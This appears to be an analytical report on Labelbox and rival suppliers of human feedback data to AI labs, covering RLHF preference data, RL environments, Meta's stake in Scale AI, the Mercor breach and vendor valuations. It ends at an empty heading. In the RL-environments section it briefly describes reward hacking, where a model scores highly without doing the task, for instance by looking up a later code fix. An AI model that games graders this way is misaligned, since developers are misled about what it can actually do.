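# Labelbox and its rivals in supplying human feedback data to AI labs

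## How AI labs buy human feedback and what Labelbox sells

Labelbox is a San Francisco data vendor started in 2018. It recruits people to write, compare and grade the answers of AI models, and sells the results to AI developers for training and testing their models. The biggest buyers are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Labelbox's rivals include Surge AI, Mercor, Turing, Invisible Technologies and Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in June 2025.

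A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of treating a user. Labs then shape its behavior in a stage called post-training, for which they need human feedback. Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, so labs use records of human preferences as a stand-in, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introduction to the field.

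### One job, from order to delivery

A lab that wants its model to write better short poems might place a small order with a vendor, sending it a batch of prompts, two answers to each, and guidelines on what counts as good. In Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on the subject, students had to choose the better of two poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different model. When a paid annotator makes that choice, the prompt, the two poems and the choice form one record of preference data.

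The vendor first has to find people whose judgments are useful. Research teams have published how they collect preferences, which gives a fair idea of the routine. *HPSv3* (2025), a study of preferences between generated images, describes an entrance test. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, and newcomers then had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set correctly. In the main collection, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and the team trained only on pairs where confidence in the majority choice was above 95%.

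Annotators can also check labels by discussing their disagreements. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese-language reward models, describes 29 annotators who each made about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every twelve minutes. Two people judged each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. They settled differences by consulting the guidelines and escalated cases they couldn't resolve, ultimately to the developers. Labelbox's software has a simpler process in which a reviewer approves an item, rejects it for rework, or picks the best label when several people have labelled the same item. Alignerr, Labelbox's network of annotators, lists preference comparisons among its task types and tells its members that others may review some of their work.

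The vendor delivers the records and the lab trains on them. The usual method is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The lab first trains a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, r. The gap between two such numbers gives the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model gives the first goldfish poem 2.0 and the second 0.8. The gap is 1.2, so the model predicts that 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%, of people would pick the first poem. If the annotator picked the first poem, training widens the gap slightly. If the annotator picked the second, training pushes the scores the opposite way, and more than three times as hard, because the prediction was off by 0.77 instead of 0.23. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing.

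Once the reward model predicts human choices well enough, the lab has the language model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model towards high scores. People no longer read each answer. Any preference the annotators shared, good or bad, can therefore pass through the scores into the language model.

Real orders are often more detailed than the goldfish example. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a ByteDance model that handles images and text, describes annotators comparing several answers on a five-point scale and also choosing the one that would need the least editing. An existing reward model ranks the answers beforehand, which saves time but shows a machine's ranking to the annotators whose independent judgment the lab is paying for.

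### What else a lab can order

| Product | What people make | What the lab does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | A choice between two goldfish poems | Trains a reward model |
| Written demonstration | A good goldfish poem | Trains the model to imitate it |
| Rubric | A list of criteria for a good poem | Has a person or a model grade answers against it |
| Evaluation data | Prompts with reference answers or rubrics | Measures the model, without training on them |
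| RL environment | A simulated workplace with tasks and a grader | Lets the model act, then reinforces what scored well |

The products overlap. Labs can use a rubric to grade a test or to score answers in training. Labelbox also sells side-by-side comparisons for evaluation, where choices between two answers help rank models.

One of the few Labelbox jobs that a customer has described in detail also produced evaluation data. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) presents a test of 820 problems from Meta's AI division. In one problem, the model sees a letter dated October 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead and has to say which building hosted the meeting the letter describes. A good answer points out that ZIP codes were introduced only in 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. Mathematicians, software engineers and specialists in law, medicine and finance worked on the problems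 and wrote rubrics for 528 of them, typically with six criteria each. Each criterion has to make sense without the reference answer, so a criterion about the length of a side has to include the figure, as in "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters". The team tried the rubrics on several AI judges, rewrote criteria that produced uncertain judgments, and put every problem through two rounds of human review. The work took about 11 hours per problem, or roughly 9,000 hours in total.

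It is less clear how much of that was Labelbox's work. Patel and colleagues thank the company for "annotation support" and credit two other research teams with 50 problems each. In its customer story, Labelbox says it produced all 820 problems, along with the rubrics and the review, but its *When benchmarks saturate, what comes next?* says only that its team helped with the annotation. The smaller claim is safer because Patel and colleagues specifically credit other teams with 100 problems, which the customer story omits, though acknowledgments can understate paid work.

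RL environments take more work to build. Barber and Denain describe them in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, drawing on interviews with 18 people at labs and environment companies. They say an environment consists of the actions a model can take and the setting in which it acts, such as an imitation of Excel. Each task adds an instruction, such as making a pivot table of revenue by region, and a grader that checks the outcome. Labelbox's *Environments for post-training, at scale* gives an accounting example in which an expert in paying suppliers explains how to match an order, a receipt and an invoice. Labelbox then builds a mock inbox, spreadsheets and accounting system, and a grader that checks whether the model flags a wrong price and never pays a bill twice.

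The last step is to tune the difficulty so that the model neither fails nor passes every attempt at a task, because training relies on the contrast between good and bad attempts. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%. Their greatest worry was reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the job, for instance by looking up the fix in a later version of the same code. Most said a task costs $200 to $2,000, and contracts often reach six or seven figures a quarter.

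Labelbox reports that training a model called Inkling 2 Small on its science and engineering tasks raised the model's score on unseen tasks from 5.2% to 21.5%, with one attempt per task. Labelbox ran the test itself in November 2026, and the test covered the same subjects as the training data. The result is evidence that models can learn from the data, but it doesn't show how the data compares with a rival's.

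### What a vendor learns about a lab

To do any of this, a vendor has to see things that the lab would rather keep private. The answers being compared may come from models that nobody outside the lab has used, as when ByteDance's team drew them from its best in-house models. The guidelines describe what a model does badly. Even the size of an order matters, since a lab that suddenly wants thousands of spreadsheet tasks reveals something about its next model.

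Scale AI accidentally exposed such files. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, they included at least seven confidential Google manuals on particular faults of the chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should deal with them. Other files covered at least ten xAI projects, one of them a set of 700 prompts for improving conversation. The exposed files also included Meta's standards for expressive speech.

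Labs have some ways to protect their plans. Barber and Denain found that labs build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential and partly to save the vendor's margin. A lab can also pay about four to five times the ordinary price for exclusive use of an environment, which keeps it from competitors but doesn't hide the lab's plans from the vendor. Spreading orders among vendors limits what any one of them can piece together. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in June 2025 that her company works with many data vendors, though the reason she gave was diversity of supply, not secrecy (Fortune, 2025). Labs must otherwise rely on trust, which is why customers value a vendor's neutrality, meaning its independence from any lab that competes with them.

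### From software to finished data

Labelbox began by selling software for labelling data and has since become a supplier of labelling work. *Investing in Labelbox* (Levine, 2020), written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was backing the company, describes the early business. A customer that wanted a model to recognise weeds in a field, for example, might have thousands of photographs and a team to mark the weeds in them, either its own staff or an outside firm's. The team did the marking in Labelbox's online workspace, where managers could watch its progress. Levine counted it as a strength that customers did not depend on any single supplier of labelling work.

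Labelbox's chief executive, Manu Sharma, explained the change in *AI's Unsung Hero*, a podcast from the same investor (Sharma and Bornstein, 2025). He said many businesses had stopped building models and were renting them from the labs, while the labs were spending billions on models and data. The shift was hard, he said, because Labelbox's engineers and salespeople all worked as they would at a software firm. By November 2024, Labelbox offered customers a choice of its software, a managed service in which its own project managers ran the labelling, and a marketplace called Alignerr Connect for hiring annotators directly (Labelbox, 2024).

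Labelbox now uses the name Horizon for the environments and evaluations it makes for labs. A newer product for other businesses, Recursion, runs AI agents on recurring jobs such as fixing software bugs, according to Labelbox's *Where AI learns to do real work*.

A customer who buys annotation software pays for access, finds its own annotators and is responsible for their mistakes, and serving one more customer costs the seller little. A vendor of finished data has to recruit, pay and check the annotators itself, so wages take up a good part of the price of each order, and the vendor is responsible for bad work. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. Labelbox says it runs a service inside Google Cloud where a customer sets the criteria for judging its model and gets reviewed human ratings back within days. This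 service falls between selling software and selling finished data.

### Alignerr: recruiting, testing and paying experts

Most of the people who do the work for these products come from Alignerr. BHRC's *Alignerr*, an entry in the human-rights organisation's company database, describes it as a gig platform that contracts freelancers. Almost all other public information about how Alignerr works comes from Labelbox or from Alignerr's help pages.

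Alignerr tells newcomers that applicants first talk to Zara, an AI interviewer that checks their background, experience and English. Some jobs require another Zara interview on the subject itself, such as one on web development mentioned in an advertisement copied by the job site Catalitium. Successful applicants sign a contract, install time-tracking software and connect a payment account. They can also take assessments to prove their level in a field. None of this guarantees work. Alignerr matches people to projects by demand, skills and availability, then emails them an offer with the pay rate. They can turn down the offer.

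Labelbox has moved to automate more of its recruiting. On 10 February 2026, Labelbox (2026) announced that it had bought Upcraft, a company founded in 2021 that made AI agents for sales work. Labelbox plans to use the agents to help recruit, engage and support experts, and Upcraft's chief executive, Greg Caplan, took charge of growing the expert network. Labelbox did not give a price in the announcement. It promised higher-quality data, but that improvement has not yet been shown.

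The size of Labelbox's expert network is unclear. The company claimed "millions" of experts in July 2025, "over 1 million" in February 2026 and more than 4 million later that year, but did not say how many had done paid work. In 2024 it had said that it gave customers the top 3% of talent. If 4 million people had passed that filter, about 133 million would have applied, so the large figures probably count sign-ups.

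The fullest account of pay is Labelbox's *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* (2025), which relies on internal figures. According to the report, experts earn $35 to more than $125 an hour, with an average of $50 to $75. At that average, pay alone for the 9,000 hours behind Meta's test would total $450,000 to $675,000, though neither company has given the actual cost. The report also says that 80% of contributors hold at least a bachelor's degree, but its breakdown (47% bachelor's, 33% master's, 11% doctorates) adds up to 91%. Advertised pay starts below the report's $35 minimum. Alignerr's *AI Training for Generalist* (2025) offered $15 to $150 an hour, and its *AI Training for Technical Writers* (2025) offered $30 to $60.

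Alignerr pays by the hour, by the task or by the turn, meaning each message in a conversation, and sends the money weekly. Some projects pay annotators only for tasks that reviewers accept. Reviewers get an hourly wage even when annotators do not. Under the older rules in Labelbox's *Alignerr FAQs*, only clocked time counted, and the clock stopped after five minutes without activity in the editor, which was awkward for work that can involve a lot of reading elsewhere.

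Workers' own accounts are few and anonymous. In a 2024 Glassdoor review titled *Not reliable*, one worker complained of waiting months for projects, late payment and team leads who stopped replying. Another gave Alignerr full marks in January 2026, saying that real people review the assessments and that workers who fail one still get a project.

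## Did Meta's stake in Scale AI drive its customers away?

Meta's stake probably drove away Scale AI's largest customer, Google. OpenAI left too, but it had started leaving months earlier. There is little public evidence about other labs. Scale's revenue still rose that year, though Meta's own orders may explain the rise.

On 12 June 2025, Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale and hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on "superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025). The deal gave Meta 49% of Scale and valued the company at about $29 billion, roughly twice its earlier valuation. According to Weinberg's *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake*, the cash was to go to Scale's existing shareholders, so Scale did not gain that money to spend on its business.

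Meta's shares in Scale carry no voting rights. Jason Droege, who succeeded Wang as interim chief executive, said Meta had "no preferential access", according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). But the two companies still have close ties. Wang took about ten Scale employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). He is now both Meta's chief AI officer and Scale's chairman, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Two people told Albergotti (2025), of the news site Semafor, that a large part of Meta's investment required Scale to do future work for Meta.

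### Which customers left

Reuters gave the fullest account of Google's plans in a story that the Sri Lankan news site Ada Derana carried as *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue of $870 million, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Five people told Reuters that Google now planned to leave Scale and had talked to several of its rivals that week. Two said the contracts would let Google leave quickly.

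| Customer | Reported action | Evidence | Before the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Phased out its work with Scale | A spokesperson confirmed it | Already cutting back |
| Google | Planned to leave | Five unnamed sources; Google declined to comment | Adding other vendors, but planning to spend more with Scale |
| Microsoft | Backed away | Unnamed sources; Microsoft declined to comment | No reports |
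| xAI | Looked for a way out | One unnamed source; xAI did not respond | No reports |

Only OpenAI has openly confirmed that it left Scale, though Google came close. Perrigo reports in *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (2025) that spokespeople for both companies declined to comment, but each pointed him to news stories that said the companies were winding down their work with Scale. Google is unlikely to have done that if it meant to stay.

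Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, disagreed, telling CNBC (2025) that November, "We're still in business with all our customers." This appears to contradict OpenAI's confirmed exit, unless he meant only the remaining customers. Scale's website listed Meta as a customer at the time but not OpenAI, Google or xAI. Their absence is weak evidence that they had left, because labs often prefer not to name their suppliers.

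### Three explanations

Scale's rivals said labs now needed neutral suppliers. Jonathan Siddharth, chief executive of Turing, told Reuters that neutrality was "no longer optional, it's essential". Garrett Lord of Handshake, a vendor with a network of academics, compared the labs to carmakers, which wouldn't want a competitor seeing how their plants work. Ryan Kolln of Appen, another vendor, told Perrigo that it had become much harder to manage what Meta could find out about other labs.

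A lab had good reason to leave Scale even if Meta never saw any customer's data and the lab thought a leak unlikely. A vendor learns about a lab's unreleased models and their faults, and people who know such things can change employers, as Wang and his colleagues did. Other vendors were also ready to take the work.

OpenAI gave a different reason for leaving. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI needed more expertise than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). OpenAI had moved on to models that reason through problems and agents that carry out tasks. Scale had built its business on large numbers of cheap contractors who labelled images and answered simple questions, and it recruited specialists only later. A lab that needs a physicist to write out a difficult solution gains little from a large crowd of contractors, regardless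 of who owns the company.

A Scale spokesperson told Perrigo that the company's commitment to protecting customers' data had not changed, and blamed the confusion on "smaller competitors who seek to gain from promoting false claims". The competitors did stand to gain, and none of these reports alleged that Meta had obtained another lab's data through Scale. Scale also had a strong commercial reason to keep customers' secrets, since a single proven leak to Meta could have driven other customers away. But Scale was asking labs to trust its safeguards, and its accidental exposure of Google, xAI and Meta files showed that these could fail.

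### Had the labs already started to leave?

OpenAI had begun leaving Scale AI before Meta's deal. It told CNBC (2025) on 18 June that it had been winding down its work with Scale for six to twelve months, which puts the start between June and December 2024. It also said the deal had not influenced its decision. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the exit as its own plan, but Reuters' sources also dated the decision to several months before the deal.

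But OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said only days earlier that the company meant to keep using Scale. According to Metz, she argued that acquisitions were bound to happen and that OpenAI didn't want to "ice the ecosystem" over them. Perhaps OpenAI had been cutting its orders without having decided to stop. If so, the deal may have hastened the end of its work with Scale, but it did not start the decline in orders. OpenAI was also a smaller loss to Scale than its fame suggests, because it spent far less there than Google did.

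Google, by contrast, was planning to increase its spending with Scale by a third, from $150 million to $200 million. Three people told Reuters that Google had been trying to diversify its suppliers for more than a year, but until the week of the deal it seems to have been doing so while still buying more from Scale. The $200 million figure comes from one unnamed person. If it is right, Google's sudden change of plan is the best evidence that Meta's stake drove a customer away.

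### Ownership or quality?

Meta had no reason to fear its own stake in Scale, so its use of Scale's rivals suggests that ownership was not Scale's only problem. Five people told Zeff and Temkin, for *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* (August 2025), that TBD Labs, the core of Meta's superintelligence effort, was using Surge and Mercor as well as Scale. Several sources said the lab's researchers considered Scale's data low quality and preferred the other two. A Meta spokesperson denied that there were quality problems.

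Meta's use of other vendors is weak evidence, because labs commonly buy from several and Meta had worked with Surge and Mercor before TBD Labs existed. The complaints about quality matter more. They are anonymous, and they came from a division where new recruits and older staff were already at odds, but they match the reason OpenAI gave for leaving. Weinberg and Huang report in *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale* that Scale had also missed those targets for the year before the deal. Investors therefore already had reason to doubt its growth.

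It seems likely that Scale was weaker in expert work than its best rivals, and that this was enough to lose OpenAI as a customer. Google was planning to buy more from Scale despite this weakness, so Meta's stake was probably the deciding reason it left.

### Where the work went

Rivals reported a surge in demand within days. Siddharth told Perrigo that Turing had added $50 million in potential contracts in two weeks, and Lord said demand at Handshake had "tripled overnight". The head of Snorkel AI reported dozens of inquiries and "tens of millions of dollars" in potential deals, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI Rivals See Customer Demand Surge After Meta Investment* (2025). Labelbox's chief executive predicted hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year.

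These claims mostly describe possible business rather than revenue received. Turing's contracts were potential, Snorkel's deals were at various stages, and Labelbox's number was a forecast. Google's $200 million was the largest known sum at stake, so several vendors could each have collected hundreds of millions from Scale's departing customers only if others with similar budgets also left. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Reuters that many labs wanted to hire their own annotators, so some of the work may not have gone to Scale's rivals.

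Labs were also increasing their spending on human data regardless of the deal. Lord estimated that each leading lab spent around $1 billion a year on it, and that budgets were growing. Before Meta bought its stake in Scale, Mercor's revenue was already rising fast, and OpenAI had turned to Mercor for work that Scale once did. A rival's growth in 2025 therefore doesn't show how much work it gained because of the deal.

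### What happened to Scale

In July 2025, Scale laid off 200 employees from its data-labelling business, about 14% of its staff, and dropped 500 contractors, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*. Droege partly blamed "shifts in market demand". He then moved investment from data labelling to building AI applications for large companies and governments.

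By September, Droege was more cheerful. "We've grown every single month since the deal happened," he said in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*. That could be true even if Scale had lost a lot of business in June, because growth from a low point doesn't show how far sales had fallen.

Published revenue figures for Scale conflict, mostly because they measure different things. The most useful are the ones Scale reported to Forbes, which show revenue of just under $1 billion in 2025, up less than 15% from $870 million in 2024. Before the deal, Scale had expected $2 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

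In its review of the year, Scale AI (2026) called 2025 its biggest year of revenue ever and credited "over $1B in new business". New business usually means the value of contracts signed, which can be paid over several years. *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) gives a billion-dollar run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. A growing company's run rate normally exceeds its revenue for the year just ended, so both figures are consistent with what Scale told Forbes.

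Two outside figures fit less well. Komo, a site that publishes company profiles, puts Scale's 2025 revenue at about $2 billion, probably because it mistook the old forecast for the result. *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, by the research firm Sacra, estimates that Scale's revenue had already reached an annual rate of $1.5 billion by the end of 2024. If that were right, Scale's 2025 sales would have been at least a third below that rate. Revenue would also have had to grow very steeply late in 2024, so the estimate is probably too high.

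None of these totals shows a recovery in sales to labs other than Meta. Droege put the applications business at $200 million to $300 million. According to *Scale AI*, a profile on the jobs site Simplify, Forbes estimated that Meta had pledged to spend an amount equal to nearly half of Scale's sales every year through 2030. If both figures held for a full year with revenue of $1 billion, Meta and the applications business would together bring in roughly $700 million to $800 million, leaving $200 million to $300 million from all other data customers, including robotics companies. Google alone had paid $150 million in 2024.

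This calculation is rough, since Meta's pledge could have covered only about half of 2025 and Meta was already a customer before the deal. But revenue rose by less than $130 million in total, so Meta's orders could easily account for the increase. Scale AI reports that its data business grew strongly, did best in the second half of 2025 and is now profitable. All of that could be true even if none of Meta's rivals had returned as customers.

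Scale's government work has grown more visibly. In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Scale a $500 million contract, five times the size of a deal from the previous September, as Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported. The $500 million is a ceiling, so Scale may earn less. The contract is also weak evidence of whether AI labs trust Scale, because the Pentagon doesn't compete with Meta.

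In July 2026 Scale named Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, as its permanent chief executive. In the announcement, Scale AI (2026) claimed customer growth in both its data and applications businesses, and said its data supported "many of the major frontier labs", which it did not name. Scale expected applications to overtake data within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026).

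The latest news points the same way. In early December 2026, Scale confirmed that it had cut jobs in the team that serves frontier labs, and a person familiar with the matter put the number in the dozens (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). A spokesperson said Scale was still investing in that business and was restructuring it to suit customers' needs. Faisal names OpenAI and Google among the labs that the team helps, so some work may have continued or resumed, but neither lab has confirmed it.

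### The breach at Mercor

Hackers broke into Mercor in March 2026, which gave several labs a more immediate reason to worry about their secrets. Mercor confirmed the breach to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, but did not answer specific questions about what the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken. The group claimed to hold up to four terabytes of data. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), this included source code, a user database, recorded interviews and identity documents. The files may also have contained the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

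The labs also worried that the files might reveal how they choose data, instruct annotators and train their models. Scale's customers had feared that Meta would gain the same kind of knowledge. Nobody has publicly confirmed that such material leaked.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic made no public comment. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed Meta as a customer lost to the breach, but listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as current customers. By then, Mercor was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation the previous October.

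More labs seem to have left Scale, where the danger was hypothetical, than Mercor, where outsiders did get in. That is the opposite of what we would expect if labs put confidentiality above everything else. One likely reason is that leaving after a theft doesn't bring the files back, and a vendor can repair its security. Meta's stake in Scale would remain, but a lab that left could at least keep its future plans from Meta.

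Labs also have to consider what they would lose by switching vendors. OpenAI had turned to Mercor for expertise it couldn't get from Scale, and it would have lost that expertise by leaving. Meta could leave Mercor more easily because it already owned nearly half of Scale.

Mercor is independent of the labs but has still faced questions about its other customers. According to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, the founders of Scale and Micro1, another data vendor, criticised Mercor in December 2026 for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The critics, like those who questioned Scale's neutrality in 2025, came from competing companies.

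## Labelbox's clients and its position among rival suppliers

Labelbox is probably a much smaller supplier than Surge, Mercor or Scale, although it says it works with at least 90% of the leading American labs. Its latest funding announcement did not include revenue. Given the valuation in that announcement, Labelbox probably did not win the hundreds of millions of dollars its chief executive expected from Scale's departing customers. Meta, the only frontier lab found among its named customers, had no reason to leave Scale.

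### How the vendors compare

All six companies in the table below are private, so their figures come from interviews, leaked documents and funding announcements. Investor profiles often repeat these figures without explaining what they measure. For example, Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, says in its August 2026 profile of Surge that Mercor had a gross run rate of $2 billion in mid-2026. Mercor's financial documents show gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That averages about $102 million a month, while a $2 billion run rate means $167 million a month. Both figures can be right if sales rose steeply towards June, but the $614 million is safer to use because it covers six months of actual sales.

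Surge's figures are older. Contrary says Surge reported revenue of $1.2 billion for 2024, while *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 account of the industry, says only that Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion. Investors have not set a valuation for Surge. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge was considering raising $1 billion at a valuation of $15 billion, but a year later Contrary listed no outside investment. Mercor's valuation is the most recent of the six and comes from a $750 million round that its chief executive announced in November (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

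| Vendor | What it sells | Latest revenue | Latest valuation | Reported lab clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelbox | RL environments, expert feedback, evaluation data, agents for businesses | Undisclosed | $1.25 billion before new money, October 2026 | Meta, for one set of evaluation data |
| Scale AI | Training and evaluation data, AI applications | Just under $1 billion in 2025, as Scale told Forbes | $29 billion, June 2025 | Meta; others unnamed |
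| Surge AI | Preference data, rubrics, RL environments | $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Contrary Research | None; sought $15 billion in 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI |
| Mercor | Access to experts, evaluation data, RL environments | $614 million gross in the first half of 2026, according to The Information | $20 billion, November 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab |
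| Turing | Coding data, evaluation data, RL environments | About $300 million a year, undated, according to Contrary Research | $2.2 billion, March 2025 | OpenAI, from 2022 |
| Invisible Technologies | Human feedback for AI training | No figure found | No figure found | None found |

The revenue column mixes different measures. If a lab pays $100 for an hour of an expert's work and the expert receives $70, a vendor that reports gross revenue counts $100, while one that reports net revenue counts $30. Mercor reports gross revenue and pays a significant share of it to its experts, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explained when Mercor's annualized revenue passed $450 million. Zeff's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* reports that Mercor defended the practice as common and said Surge and Scale did the same. If so, the revenue figures for the three largest vendors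 are roughly comparable, though this relies on Mercor's account of its competitors' accounting. Contrary doesn't specify whether Turing's figure is gross or net.

Newcomers have grown so quickly that an early start in this market looks less valuable. Handshake ran a recruiting site for college students for a decade before it began selling AI training data in 2025. Contrary estimates that the data business has $1 billion in gross annualized revenue in 2026.

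Snorkel AI is a closer match for Labelbox, because it also began by selling software that helped customers label data. It switched to selling finished datasets in 2025. By September 2026 its run rate was $375 million, more than 18 times its level nearly a year earlier, according to *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That implies the earlier run rate was about $20 million. Labelbox began the same switch earlier, and investors now value it at roughly a third as much as Snorkel.

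### Did Labelbox gain hundreds of millions?

In June 2025, Labelbox's chief executive, Manu Sharma, told Reuters that customers leaving Scale would probably bring his company "hundreds of millions of new revenue" by the end of the year (Ada Derana). Taken literally, that meant at least $200 million in six and a half months. Google had planned to spend $200 million with Scale in 2025, of which a little over $100 million would have remained if it spent evenly through the year. Labelbox would have had to win all of that and nearly as much again from other customers, while Surge, Mercor, Turing and Handshake were competing for the same business.

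Labelbox has not said whether the forecast came true. The best later evidence is its announcement on 14 October 2026 of more than $100 million in new funding (Labelbox, 2026). This was its first round since raising $110 million in January 2022, according to Bipsiq's *Labelbox Raises Over $100 Million in Series E Funding* (2026). The funding combines equity, which is money invested in exchange for shares, with a credit facility, which lets Labelbox borrow. Investors agreed that the company was worth $1.25 billion before they added their cash, which is called a "pre-money" valuation. Labelbox didn't disclose how much of the funding was equity, as a commentary reproduced in Simplify's *Labelbox* points out, so outsiders can't calculate the valuation after the deal.

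Labelbox also said that it had become profitable in 2026 and had grown more than fivefold in a year. It did not specify the measure of growth, which could be total revenue, revenue from one product such as Horizon, or the value of contracts signed.

Labelbox's $1.25 billion valuation allows a rough check on its revenue. The valuation would be about 4 times revenue of $300 million, while Snorkel's $3.5 billion valuation is about 9 times its run rate. A multiple of 4 would be remarkably low for a profitable company growing that fast, which suggests that Labelbox's revenue is lower. At Snorkel's ratio, Labelbox's revenue would be about $134 million. If revenue is also what grew fivefold, Labelbox was making about $27 million a year in late 2025, when Sharma's hundreds of millions should have been arriving.

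The forecast raises the same difficulty. If Labelbox had gained $200 million in 2025, fivefold growth would have taken it to at least $1 billion in 2026, and investors would have valued it at little more than one year's revenue. By comparison, Mercor's valuation is about 10 times its reported mid-year run rate.

Sharma could still be right. Investors pay more for faster growth, and Snorkel grew 18-fold. They also pay more for a vendor that keeps a larger share of its revenue after paying its experts, and neither company has published that share. Snorkel's valuation may include the new money, in which case the comparable ratio is closer to 8. Sharma might have meant contracts that would bring in revenue over several years, and the fivefold growth might apply only to a small new product. But it would take several of these explanations together to account for so large a gap. Labelbox probably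 gained some work after Meta's deal with Scale, and Sharma probably overestimated the amount by a wide margin.

Simplify's profile also shows just 2% growth over the past year, apparently in staff. That is poor evidence of stagnation, because contractors do most of a data vendor's work. Surge reached its $1.2 billion with about 250 people, according to Contrary.

### Which labs buy from Labelbox?

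The best evidence about Labelbox's clients comes from GIM, Meta's 820-problem test, because Meta's researchers and Labelbox both confirm that Labelbox worked on it. This work produced evaluation data, so it doesn't show that Meta trains its models on Labelbox's data. It also doesn't show that Labelbox gained from Scale's loss of neutrality, since that loss was no threat to Meta.

Labelbox readily names its customers outside the frontier labs, including the Texas Rangers baseball club, which used text data to help it draft and trade players, and Virtusense, which makes a system for preventing falls. In 2022, Labelbox was one of several companies that won places on a US Air Force contract with a ceiling of $950 million. These examples mostly date from 2021 to 2023, when Labelbox was selling software, so they are little evidence of its success in supplying experts to labs.

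In March 2025 Labelbox published case studies of two unnamed "AI lab customers", one working on audio and the other on models that handle science and mathematics in several media. The studies are some evidence that labs were buying from Labelbox before Meta's deal with Scale, but because the customers are anonymous, readers can't check the accounts with them or find out how large their orders were. On a page for listeners of a technology podcast, Labelbox says the "world's leading labs" turn to it for data. The only client it names there is the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, for whom it built a transcription tool.

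No press report or contractor's account found for this report names OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as a buyer of Labelbox's training data. Labelbox runs its human-rating service inside Google Cloud, which makes Google a sales channel but doesn't show that the team behind Google's own models is a customer. Confidentiality agreements could explain the lack of reports, as they do at Surge, but Surge's and Mercor's lab clients have still become public. Both companies have much larger known sales than Labelbox.

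Labelbox's broadest claim is that it works with "90%+" of leading US AI labs (Labelbox). An older company description, quoted in The Web Radar's *Labelbox*, put the share at "the majority of leading AI labs", and Labelbox later raised it to 80%. It has not published the list of labs behind the percentage.

If that list had nine labs, missing just one would bring Labelbox's share down to 89%. So either Labelbox works with every leading lab, or it counts at least ten labs as leading. A list of ten would have to extend well beyond OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, perhaps to younger companies such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. The rise from 80% to 90% could then reflect one new customer or a change to the list.

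"Work with" is just as vague and could cover a large training contract, a trial by one research team or a subscription to the labelling software. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, puts each leading lab's annotation spending at roughly $1 billion a year. A $1 million order would be 0.1% of that budget, but it would count as much towards Labelbox's 90% as a $100 million order. The claim may well be true, but it does not show Labelbox's share of the market.

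### Why labs buy from several vendors

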